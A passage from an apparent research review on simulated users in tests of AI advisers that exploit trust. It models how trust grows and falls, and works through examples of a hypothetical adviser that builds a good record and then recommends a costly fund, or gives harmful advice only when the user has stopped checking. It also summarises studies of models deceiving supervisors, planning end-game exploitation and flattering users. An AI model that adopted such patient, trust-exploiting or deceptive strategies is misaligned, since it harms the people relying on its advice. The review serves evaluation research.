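2. The user accepts, checks or discards the answer, whichever has the highest expected value given their trust, their remaining budget and the stakes. The stakes are 0.95 for medicine and 0.85 for finance, but only 0.20 for casual questions from Reddit.
3. A check uses up part of the budget and gives the right verdict on the answer 80% of the time. The user discards an answer that fails the check. A user who wants to check but has too little budget left accepts the answer instead.
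4. The user updates the tally. A checked answer counts as 1 unit of experience, an answer accepted unchecked counts as 0.3, and an answer discarded unchecked doesn't count at all.

After each session, the budget recovers by a fixed amount.

Suppose the man with the savings adviser starts with *a* = *b* = 1. After eight good recommendations that he checked, his trust would be 9/10, or 0.90. If he had accepted all eight unchecked, it would be 3.4/4.4, or 0.77. If he became suspicious enough to discard everything the adviser sent, his trust would never recover, because he would gain no new experience.

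### The test and its tables

Zerhoudi simulated 200 users for 50 sessions each, with ten answers per session, half of them written by AI. The answers came from a dataset in which people and ChatGPT had answered the same questions. Zerhoudi assumed accuracy rates for each type of source, such as 94% for human medical answers and 71% for AI ones.

| Version | Calibration error | Answers checked | Regret, all subjects | Regret, medicine and finance |
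|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.162 | 34.5% | 0.118 | 0.122 |
| No trust component | 0.356 | 35.8% | 0.120 | 0.133 |
| No budget limit | 0.175 | 70.2% | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Always accepts | 0.121 | 0% | 0.150 | 0.171 |
| None of the three | 0.356 | 0% | 0.150 | 0.171 |

*Calibration error* is the distance between a user's trust in a source class and how often that class is right. *Regret* is, in effect, the share of answers that were false and that the user accepted. (With the assumed rates, 17.5% of the medical answers should be false, and the user who always accepts has a regret of 0.176 in medicine.)

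Almost any learning would reduce the calibration error of 0.356 that Zerhoudi uses as a baseline, because it is the error of a starting belief that never changes. The fall to 0.162 is therefore weak evidence for Zerhoudi's claim that a simulator needs a trust component. If the starting belief was 0.5 and the error is a plain average, the sources were right about 86% of the time. A user who trusted every source completely and learned nothing would then have an error of about 0.144, lower than the full model's 0.162.

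The version that always accepts still updates its trust, and it has the lowest error in the table. The error then rises with the amount of checking, although the paper argues that checked answers should bring trust closer to the truth. The inaccuracy of the checks may be the reason. If they are wrong equally often about true and false answers, a source that is right 94% of the time will seem to be right only

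0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 76%

of the time, however many answers the user checks. The paper's estimate of the worst possible bias, about 0.024, leaves this out. However, checks this unreliable should lead users to discard almost 30% of the answers they check, and the paper reports roughly 14%, so there may be another cause.

In any case, calibration error measures whether trust is accurate, and people's trust often isn't. A realistic simulated user might need a higher error.

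The trust component also has little effect on what users do. Removing it changes overall regret from 0.118 to 0.120, which is within the variation between runs. The effect is larger in medicine and finance (from 0.122 to 0.133), but on general and encyclopedic questions, users do slightly better without it. A simulated user like this would be a poor test of an adviser that builds up trust to abuse it, because extra trust would gain the adviser very little.

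The budget matters much more. Without it, simulated users check twice as often and spend the equivalent of about 0.61 of a budget per session, compared with 0.30 in the full model. With the budget, they can't keep spending more than they recover, so the 34.5% probably depends mostly on the recovery rate that Zerhoudi chose, and it isn't a prediction of how often people check.

One claim in the text doesn't match the table. According to the text, the full model achieves 94% of the reduction in high-stakes regret that users get without a budget limit, with 49% of the checks. The second figure is right, but the first should be

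(0.171 − 0.122) / (0.171 − 0.051) = 41%

So limiting users to half as many checks cost them more than half of the benefit.

### No penalty for errors

PA-User gives checked answers more weight than unchecked ones, but it doesn't give errors more weight than successes. Trust can still recover slowly after an error, because unchecked good answers count for less. For example, a user with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 might find an error by checking. Trust then returns to 0.80 after four good answers if the user checks each one, but only after 14 if the user accepts them unchecked. An experiment could test whether people who stay suspicious and keep checking also regain trust faster than people who stop.

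The budget models tiredness within a session, which prompted simulators usually leave out. An adviser could exploit it by sending several recommendations that are hard to check and then the costly fund, which the user would accept because too little budget was left to check it. But the budget doesn't model a habit of checking that fades over months.

Zerhoudi did not fit any of this to people's behaviour and says the main limitation is the lack of suitable data. Zerhoudi claims only that the components produce different kinds of behaviour, and the table supports that.

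### Trust as checking less

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. It models large populations of users and of AI developers. Each user plays ten rounds with a developer whose system is either safe or unsafe. Some users always adopt the system and never check it, some never adopt it, and some check it every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe.

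Two other kinds of user change how much they check. One checks every round until the system has been safe three times in a row, then checks with a probability of 25%. Over ten rounds with a safe system, this user checks 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 times on average. If a check reveals unsafe behaviour, the user goes back to checking every round. The other kind does the reverse, and mostly stops checking a system that has been unsafe three times in a row.

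Users who keep checking make unsafe systems less profitable for developers. In the paper's main example, a developer earns 4 per round of use, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe system earns 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 3.5. If they check, the unsafe system loses its customer after one round and averages 0.39 per round.

Users and developers in the model tend to copy whoever is doing better. In this example, when the cost of checking is low, all developers end up making safe systems. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and falls in cycles, because users stop checking once systems are safe and developers then go back to making unsafe ones. At a cost of 1, users eventually abandon the technology and developers stay unsafe. With other settings, the model can settle with everyone using safe systems, or with everyone using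 unsafe systems that are still better than not using the technology.

PA-User has no such feedback, because checking by users doesn't change how reliable its sources are. But Bashir and colleagues' developers can't behave like the savings adviser, because each one stays either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds. Safe developers never misbehave and unsafe ones never earn trust, so the rule for withdrawing trust is never used.

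The rule implies that if a developer did become unsafe, a user who trusted the system would miss the first unsafe round 75% of the time and all of the last seven rounds 13% of the time (0.75⁷). These odds would be the same after three good rounds as after three hundred. Once the user had caught the developer, three good rounds would restore full trust, the same number it took to earn it. People's trust usually takes longer to return. Bashir and colleagues have no human data either, and they call for models based on how people decide whom to trust.

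### Letting a language model write only the words

Neither of these simulators can talk to an adviser. A hybrid could, if a language model wrote the user's messages and a separate rule controlled the user's trust. The main design choice is what updates the trust state.

Several simulators let the language model determine how the user's state changes. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) has the model keep a structured report on the user's beliefs, emotions and intentions from one session to the next. The prompt tells the model to change beliefs slowly and only with good reason, but leaves it to determine what counts as slow or as a good reason. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) similarly has a model rewrite the user's state after each exchange. These designs make the state visible, which helps with debugging, but they don't guarantee that it changes as a person's would.

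Results from Proactivity-Gym, a test environment that Oh and colleagues built alongside their study of week-long logs, give reason to doubt that language models judge trust as people do. Two models rated how much users would trust various AI agents. Their ratings tracked the quality of the agents' work fairly closely (a correlation of 0.70) but depended little on whether the agents had overstepped. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.60 out of 5 for perceived competence, although it acted with the degree of independence users wanted only 52.4% of the time. Some of this is reasonable, since a competent agent can still overstep, but people who read the logs lost a lot of trust after a single overstep.

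In Oh and colleagues' Proactivity-Gym, a fixed set of rules decides whether the simulated user approves, declines or defers an agent's request for permission. The rules take into account the proposed actions, the persona, earlier decisions and a trust state. A language model then writes the reply. The software checks the agent's actions against the recorded decision, so an overly agreeable reply can't give the agent more permission. Proactivity-Gym has most of the features of the hybrid design, but the researchers wrote the rules in advance and present their human ratings as a separate, complementary study. They could use those ratings to set how far the trust state falls and recovers.

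### Rules fitted to people

*Development of a Trust-Aware User Simulator for Statistical Proactive Dialog Modeling* (Kraus, Riekenbrauck and Minker, 2023) describes a simulated user, built from recorded dialogues, whose trust depends on how an assistant offers unrequested help. The paper compares two versions, and the one that modelled the task step by step did better overall.

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) tracks a simulated counselling client's state, chooses each action using frequencies from real sessions, and has a language model write the client's words. GPT-4 and human judges rated these clients as more consistent with real ones than the clients from earlier simulators. But an explicit state doesn't guarantee realism. In *PatientAct* (2026), a simulated client with only a fixed profile came second on most measures, ahead of two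 whose states changed during the conversation. Those conversations lasted 15 turns, which may be too short for a changing state to help much.

The closest test of fitted rules comes from Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They put an equation for changing beliefs into the prompt. One of their equations, for a belief with two possibilities, is

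new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

where the strength of evidence is how much more likely it is under one possibility than the other. With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. A β above 1 means that the person overreacts to evidence, and a β below 1 means that they underreact.

Trust could be represented as the odds that the savings adviser is reliable. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and the man then finds a mistake that is four times as likely from an unreliable adviser as from a reliable one. Under Bayes' rule, the odds fall to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. The probability falls to 0.33 with β = 1.5, but only to 0.67 with β = 0.5. The same β applies to the adviser's successes and mistakes, so a simulator would need two values to give mistakes extra weight.

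Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β for each of 446 sessions of London's Old Bailey court from the verdicts in its trial records, then gave these values to language models deciding the same kinds of case. The stronger models matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better when given these values than when given a persona description. The fitted prompts had an advantage if they were tested on the same verdicts used for fitting, and the main text doesn't say whether they were.

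The models also followed the equations imperfectly. Even when told to use Bayes' rule, they convicted more often if the strongest prosecution evidence came first, although order shouldn't matter under the rule. Small models often failed to follow the equations at all. After special training, three small models still missed the correct belief by an average of 0.17 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 when tested with unfamiliar parameter values. Errors that large would hide the changes in trust in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which averaged at most 5 points out of 100 after a single trial. It is safer to have ordinary software do the calculation and give the language model only the result.

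### Building and testing the full hybrid

A simulator could fit a trust state to people's trust in an AI system over several sessions and have a language model write the user's words. A limited search found no test of this design, but its parts exist. Researchers could use repeated trust ratings to estimate each person's starting trust and separate weights for successes and errors, as Guo and Yang did. They would also need data on when people check or follow advice. The software would then decide whether the simulated user follows, checks or refuses the advice, and the language model would put that decision into words.

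The adviser's words are the hardest part to include. A rule that updates trust using only successes and errors ignores apologies and excuses, so an adviser that manipulates people through conversation will seem less dangerous than it is. The language model could classify each of the adviser's messages, for example as an apology or a denial, and pass the label to the rule. But researchers would then need human data on how much each kind of message changes trust, and the adviser might fool the classifier.

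A fair test would use people whose data were not used in the fitting. For each session, it should compare how often the hybrid, an ordinary persona prompt, and a simulated user with fixed trust follow bad advice. The fixed-trust user matters because, as with Shapira and colleagues' memoryless players, a simulator may predict people's choices fairly well without any change in trust.

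## How missing trust dynamics distort tests of trust exploitation

A test that uses a simulated user with fixed trust may misestimate how much harm an adviser does by exploiting trust. The size of the error depends on when the adviser misbehaves and whether the user finds out. A calculation with Guo and Yang's Beta model illustrates this.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The man with the savings adviser starts with *a* = *b* = 1, so his trust is 0.50, and his trust is also his chance of following any recommendation. The adviser gives him eight good recommendations and then a harmful one. He notices the harm before the next session, whether or not he followed the advice. Four more good recommendations follow, and then a second harmful one. Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 4 to *b*, so his chances of following the harmful recommendations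 are

first: 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90

second: 13 / (13 + 5) = 0.72

If each harmful recommendation that he follows counts as one unit of harm, the expected total is 1.62. Two kinds of simulated user give different totals for the same adviser:

| User | First harmful recommendation | Second | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man (a failure counts four times as much as a success) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
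| Simulated, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.77 |
| Simulated, no memory | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The test understates the adviser's harm by 38% with the user without memory and overstates it by 9% with the user with equal weights. The 9% error comes entirely from the second recommendation.

People can also check advice before following it. Suppose a check always exposes a harmful recommendation, and the user checks with probability *c*. The chance that the recommendation succeeds is then

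P(harm) = trust × (1 − *c*)

By week nine, the man has looked things up many times without finding a problem, and his chance of checking has fallen to 0.1. A simulated user might have gained as much trust but still check half the time. The first harmful recommendation then succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81 against the man and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 against the simulated user. A test with this simulator would therefore underestimate the probability of harm by almost half, even though the simulator's trust ratings matched the man's. If the simulated user's trust had also stayed at 0.50, the probability would be 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25.

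Starting the man's trust at 0.50 makes its growth look important, but people may start higher. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people tended to rely heavily on AI advisers from the start and less once they had evidence of errors. In its first experiment, an always-correct assistant that disagreed with people persuaded them 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. If the man started with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, a trust of 0.80, the expected harm would be 0.92 + 0.76 = 1.68. A user without memory whose trust stayed at 0.80 would give a similar figure, 1.60. The difference in checking would then matter much more than the difference in trust.

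### The direction of each error

Each part of human trust dynamics that a simulator lacks biases the result in a particular direction, if the rest of the simulator is right:

| What the simulator lacks | Effect on measured harm | Chance that harmful advice succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of trust | Too low | 0.50 instead of 0.90 (first recommendation) |
| Complacency | Too low | 0.45 instead of 0.81 (first recommendation, with checking) |
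| Aversion after an error | Too high for repeated harm | 0.93 instead of 0.72 (second recommendation) |
| Slow recovery | Too high for repeated harm | 0.90 instead of 0.72 (second recommendation) |

The user in the third row ignores the error. In the fourth row, the user's trust falls after the error as much as the man's does, but it recovers fully after four good sessions. Simulated users who give an AI system overly positive feedback may have one of these two problems.

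Conversely, if simulated users never regain trust after the AI makes a mistake, a second harmful recommendation will look less dangerous than it is.

The errors can also offset each other. A user without memory lacks both growth and aversion, so its trust at the second harmful recommendation can be too low (0.50 instead of 0.72 if trust starts at 0.50) or slightly too high (0.80 instead of 0.76 if trust starts at 0.80). Evaluators who know only that their simulated user has no memory can't tell whether their test overestimates or underestimates repeated harm. An explicit trust state would at least let them vary growth, aversion and recovery separately.

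### The right total and the wrong ranking

A simulated user can still rank two advisers wrongly after evaluators adjust it until the total harm matches human data. In the first example, a simulated user that follows every recommendation with probability 0.81 gives the right total of 1.62, because its error on the first recommendation cancels its error on the second.

Two hypothetical advisers each give one recommendation per session for twelve sessions. The patient adviser gives eleven good recommendations and then a harmful one that costs the man $250. The frequent adviser gives a harmful recommendation that costs him $100 in each of sessions 4, 8 and 12, and good ones in the other sessions. The man again notices each loss before the next session, and nobody checks the recommendations in advance.

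| User | Total in the first example | Expected loss, patient adviser | Expected loss, frequent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 1.62 | $231 | $191 |
| Simulated, fixed trust of 0.81 | 1.62 | $203 | $243 |
| Simulated, equal weights | 1.77 | $231 | $235 |
| Simulated, no memory (0.50) | 1.00 | $125 | $150 |

The man loses more money to the patient adviser, but the frequent adviser looks worse in tests with all three simulated users. The man becomes warier after each loss, and by session 12 he follows the frequent adviser only 53% of the time. The patient adviser recommends its bad fund when his trust is highest.

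An adviser can do less harm overall by giving more bad advice. Suppose the patient adviser's last recommendation costs $1,000 if the man follows it, for an expected loss of $923. If the adviser also gives a bad tip worth $10 in session 4, and the man notices, the expected loss falls to $696 because the small loss makes him trust the adviser less. A simulated user without memory does not become warier, so the extra tip raises the expected loss from $500 to $505.

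Some evidence suggests that language models would choose the patient strategy. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated online market with language models as sellers. When the researchers probed their intentions, all the sellers planned to exploit the end of the market, when a damaged reputation would no longer matter. These were plans rather than completed frauds. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), manipulative agents tried to lead other agents astray in a simulated New York, and repeated steering and delayed compromise worked best. But the victims were language models too, so the same tactics may not work best on people.

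### Harm that the user doesn't notice

So far the man has noticed every loss, but he may never notice a fund's high charges. If he counts the first harmful recommendation as one more good one, his chance of following the second harmful one is 14/15, or 0.93, and the expected harm rises to 1.83. A simulated user that reacts to errors exactly as a human would still gives 1.62 if the evaluators tell it about the harm.

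The ranking also changes if the man counts all the harmful recommendations as good. The frequent adviser then costs him $261, while the patient one still costs $231. In that case, the simulated users with the wrong dynamics would have happened to rank the two correctly.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, with feedback, people followed a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. The paper points out that people who act on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for feedback, and that bad results can have many causes besides the advice.

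In *When AI Persuades* (2026), an AI gave people explanations, some of them deliberately misleading. People's trust tended to be lower after a longer run of misleading explanations that they had detected (a correlation of −0.28) and higher after a longer run of honest ones (0.32).

People may also notice the signs of manipulation only afterwards. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested language models as partners in the kind of long text conversation that romance scammers use. Participants trusted the language model more than the human partner. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a language model, 20 of the 22 participants could identify which one. A simulated user that rereads the whole transcript with a test of manipulation in mind may resemble these participants after the reveal more than before it.

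Even people who notice bad advice may not suspect a motive. Participants in the experiment with feedback knew that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong, but thought it about as likely to be mistaken as to be instructed to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A simulated user that is quicker than people to blame a conflict of interest may lose too much trust after an error.

Evaluators therefore have to decide what the user finds out, and when, separately from how the user reacts. They could run the same test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback and no feedback, and report each result separately.

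### What simulated users remember in existing tests

Many tests are too short for trust to develop. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) put simulated users in eight decision-making situations but allowed at most one turn of interaction. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) allows up to six turns in a single conversation, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the user. Its developers chose Sonnet after five experts rated how realistically six models played users. Such ratings can't show whether a model fails to develop trust as people do, because even a real person has little time to develop trust in six turns. Tests of this length will probably understate any harm that depends on the AI first building a good record with the user.

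*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer test. The model under test works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup, while another model plays its supervisor. Random events, such as the loss of survey data, give the tested model an incentive to make things up. The supervisor keeps recent exchanges word for word, summaries of older ones, and a trust score between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. It isn't told about deceptions and has to detect them itself. After the last task, a separate auditor model reviews the whole record.

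The auditor found deception in all eleven models, which date from 2024 or 2025, at rates from 21% of interactions for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early version of DeepSeek V3. Models that deceived more received lower trust scores. Xu and colleagues average these scores over all 14 tasks, which hides how trust fell or recovered from task to task.

The supervisor's trust also has little direct effect on what it accepts, because a task is complete once a separate score for satisfaction with the work is high enough. A supervisor who distrusts the model but likes its report can still accept it. The supervisor also evaluates every attempt, while a human manager might only skim the fourteenth report after thirteen good ones. Because the test lacks this complacency, it probably underestimates how much deception would get past a manager. The gap matters less for the main aim of Xu and colleagues,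 which was to measure how often models deceive.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses an equation as the simulated user. The user starts undecided between two hypotheses and updates its belief by Bayes' rule over 100 rounds of conversation with a chatbot. The equation doesn't account for the chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The more sycophantic the chatbot, the more often users spiralled into a false belief. The user's belief carries over from one round to the next, but the simulation never reveals to the user that the chatbot misled it, and the user's trust in the chatbot never changes.

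A simulated user whose trust stays fixed is a reasonable model of someone who never discovers the harm, although a real person might also come to trust the chatbot more, which would make the harm worse. For someone whose friends or doctor correct them along the way, the simulation probably overstates the later harm, because the simulated user doesn't lose trust after learning of the chatbot's mistakes. The simulation also can't represent what people learn between sessions, because it covers one long conversation.

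Some papers acknowledge such limits. Hu's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When AI Flatters Too Much* (2026), had 128 simulated young adults discuss self-driving cars and then AI in society with either a flattering or a neutral model. A small Llama model generated both the users and the AI's replies. Each discussion lasted three turns because longer ones made the users' context too large and crashed the session. The users seem to have remembered the first discussion during the second, but the AI gave no bad advice for them to discover. With so few turns, the most likely bias is that trust grew too little.

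The flattering model scored higher than the neutral one on perceived trustworthiness (6.02 against 5.80 out of 7). It also scored higher on trust (4.43 against 4.22), but that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.06 to 0.47, so flattery could still have raised trust by almost half a point. Hu cites an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Hu describes the thesis results as exploratory rather than direct evidence of human behaviour, and recommends repeating the study with people.

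None of these simulated users experiences time as a person does. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation this might be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it could signal serious trouble, even though the amount of text is similar. A simulated user that treats more text as more time may fail to distinguish eight messages from eight weeks. The paper adds that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and that their scenarios become less realistic over longer periods.

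*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks simulating delusion-prone users depend on "implicit theories of user behavior". It suggests replaying real conversations or training simulators on them. Replaying a conversation preserves what a real person said, but that person was answering a different chatbot and can't react to anything new that the tested chatbot says.

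### When a comparison survives a biased simulator

Evaluators often want to know which of two AI systems is more dangerous, which may not require measuring exactly how much harm each one does. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out conditions under which a comparison using simulated users can replace one using people. Its framework adapts a method from medicine, where researchers may use an early measurement, called a *surrogate*, in place of a later outcome.

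In a test of two advisers, the surrogate is the harm to simulated users. Researchers first run a study that records both human and simulated harm, and learn the relationship between them:

μ(*x*, *y*) = average human harm, for people with traits *x* and simulated harm *y*

They then run a larger test with simulated users only, convert each simulated result with μ, and compare the averages for the two advisers. This gives the right difference under two conditions:

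- *Surrogacy*: once the researchers know a user's traits and simulated harm, knowing which adviser the user had tells them nothing more about the human harm.
- *Comparability*: the relationship between simulated and human harm is the same in the larger test as in the human study, and the human study covers the same range of cases.

A simulator can rank two advisers correctly even if it gets the amount of harm wrong. If human harm is always twice the simulated harm, the simulated difference between the advisers will have the right sign and half the right size. If μ is any straight line that slopes upward, the simulated averages will rank the advisers correctly even without being converted to human harm. If μ is a curve, the unconverted averages can be in the wrong order, for example when one adviser causes rare large losses and the other causes frequent small ones.

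Missing trust dynamics violate the surrogacy condition. Suppose the patient adviser's harmful recommendation costs $300 instead of $250. A simulated user without memory would then have an expected loss of $150 with either adviser, while the man would lose $277 to the patient adviser and $191 to the frequent one. No formula can convert $150 into both numbers unless it also includes which adviser caused the loss. Persson and colleagues show that averaging several simulated answers for each user reduces random noise, but more runs wouldn't help here because the expected losses are equal.

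A comparison between two advisers is much more reliable when both put the user through the same history. Suppose each gives eight good recommendations and then suggests a bad fund, which costs the user $250 with one adviser and $200 with the other. A simulated user with any fixed level of trust above zero will rank the advisers correctly, provided that people would find the two bad recommendations equally convincing and check them equally often. The comparison becomes less reliable when the advisers differ in when, how often or how visibly they misbehave, which are the main ways strategies of trust exploitation differ.

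Evaluators might avoid this problem by using the session-by-session record as the surrogate instead of the total. The conversion could then give more weight to harm that follows a long run of clean sessions, but evaluators would need human data on such runs to learn the weights.

Simulated effects can fall far short of human ones even when the outcome is a single click, with no history between the reader and an adviser. Persson and colleagues used 417 experiments in which the news site Upworthy had randomly shown readers a headline phrased as a question or one that wasn't. Questions reduced clicks. GPT-4o mini predicted the right direction but only 39% of the human effect. The two best conversions raised this to 68% and 62%, based on their published averages. The paper describes this as closing the gap because the remaining difference is small enough to be chance.

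The researchers also propose testing the surrogacy condition on earlier experiments that have human results, by checking whether the converted simulated results match the human results on average for each treatment. If they don't match, the condition fails, but even if they do, it may still fail for a new treatment. In one of their simulations, a conversion learned from two old treatments gave an effect of about 0.58 for a new one whose true effect was 0.72, because the new treatment worked partly in a way that the simulated outcome didn't capture. An adviser that exploits trust in a new way could cause the same problem.

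Estimating harm over months also requires assuming that short-term results predict long-term ones. Persson and colleagues recommend a human pilot study, with more participants when a wrong decision would have serious consequences or the treatment is new. Tests of trust exploitation meet both criteria, but ethical limits would restrict the pilot.

An easier check is to repeat the test with a different simulator. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy, tested three AI assistants with several simulated users. Sycophancy rates were 38–42% for DeepSeek, 57–64% for GLM and 67–72% for Gemini, so the order was the same with every simulator. A second kind of failure, which includes detached replies to someone who has shared vulnerable feelings, became much more common with stronger simulators. Evaluators should distrust a ranking that changes with the simulator. A stable ranking is only somewhat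 reassuring, since all the simulators may lack the same thing. For example, the frequent adviser came out worse with every simulated user in the earlier table.

### Simulated users as a screening tool

For screening, evaluators can simulate a user who trusts completely and never checks, rather than a typical user. Every harmful recommendation then succeeds, so the expected harm in the first example is 2.00, an upper limit for that sequence of advice. If even this limit is low, evaluators can conclude that the sequence would do little damage without knowing much about human trust. Mitchell and colleagues also value simulations for studying risks that are not yet visible in real use.

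This only works if the adviser would give people the same sequence, but an adviser that plans ahead may adapt to its user. Suppose it recommends the costly fund in week nine only if the user left its last five recommendations unchecked. If a person checks 10% of the time in those weeks, the chance that all five go unchecked is 0.9⁵, or 59%, but if a simulated user checks 50% of the time, it is 0.5⁵, or 3%. The simulator's excessive checking therefore makes the adviser less likely to recommend the costly fund, and makes the recommendation less likely to succeed if it does.

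Multiplying the probability that the adviser recommends the fund by the earlier success rates gives an expected harm of 0.59 × 0.81 = 0.48 for the person and 0.03 × 0.45 = 0.014 for the simulated user. The person's expected harm is more than thirty times as high. In 20 test runs with the simulated user, there is a 53% chance that the adviser never recommends the fund.

A null result therefore doesn't show that an adviser is safe. Even if simulated users behaved exactly like people, finding no harmful recommendations in 20 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. More runs would lower that figure, but only for users who behave like the simulated one. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that simulated users can't reveal kinds of risk absent from their training data. Evaluators who find nothing should report how the simulated user behaved, including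 how often it checked the advice and over how many sessions, so that others can judge which real users the result might apply to.
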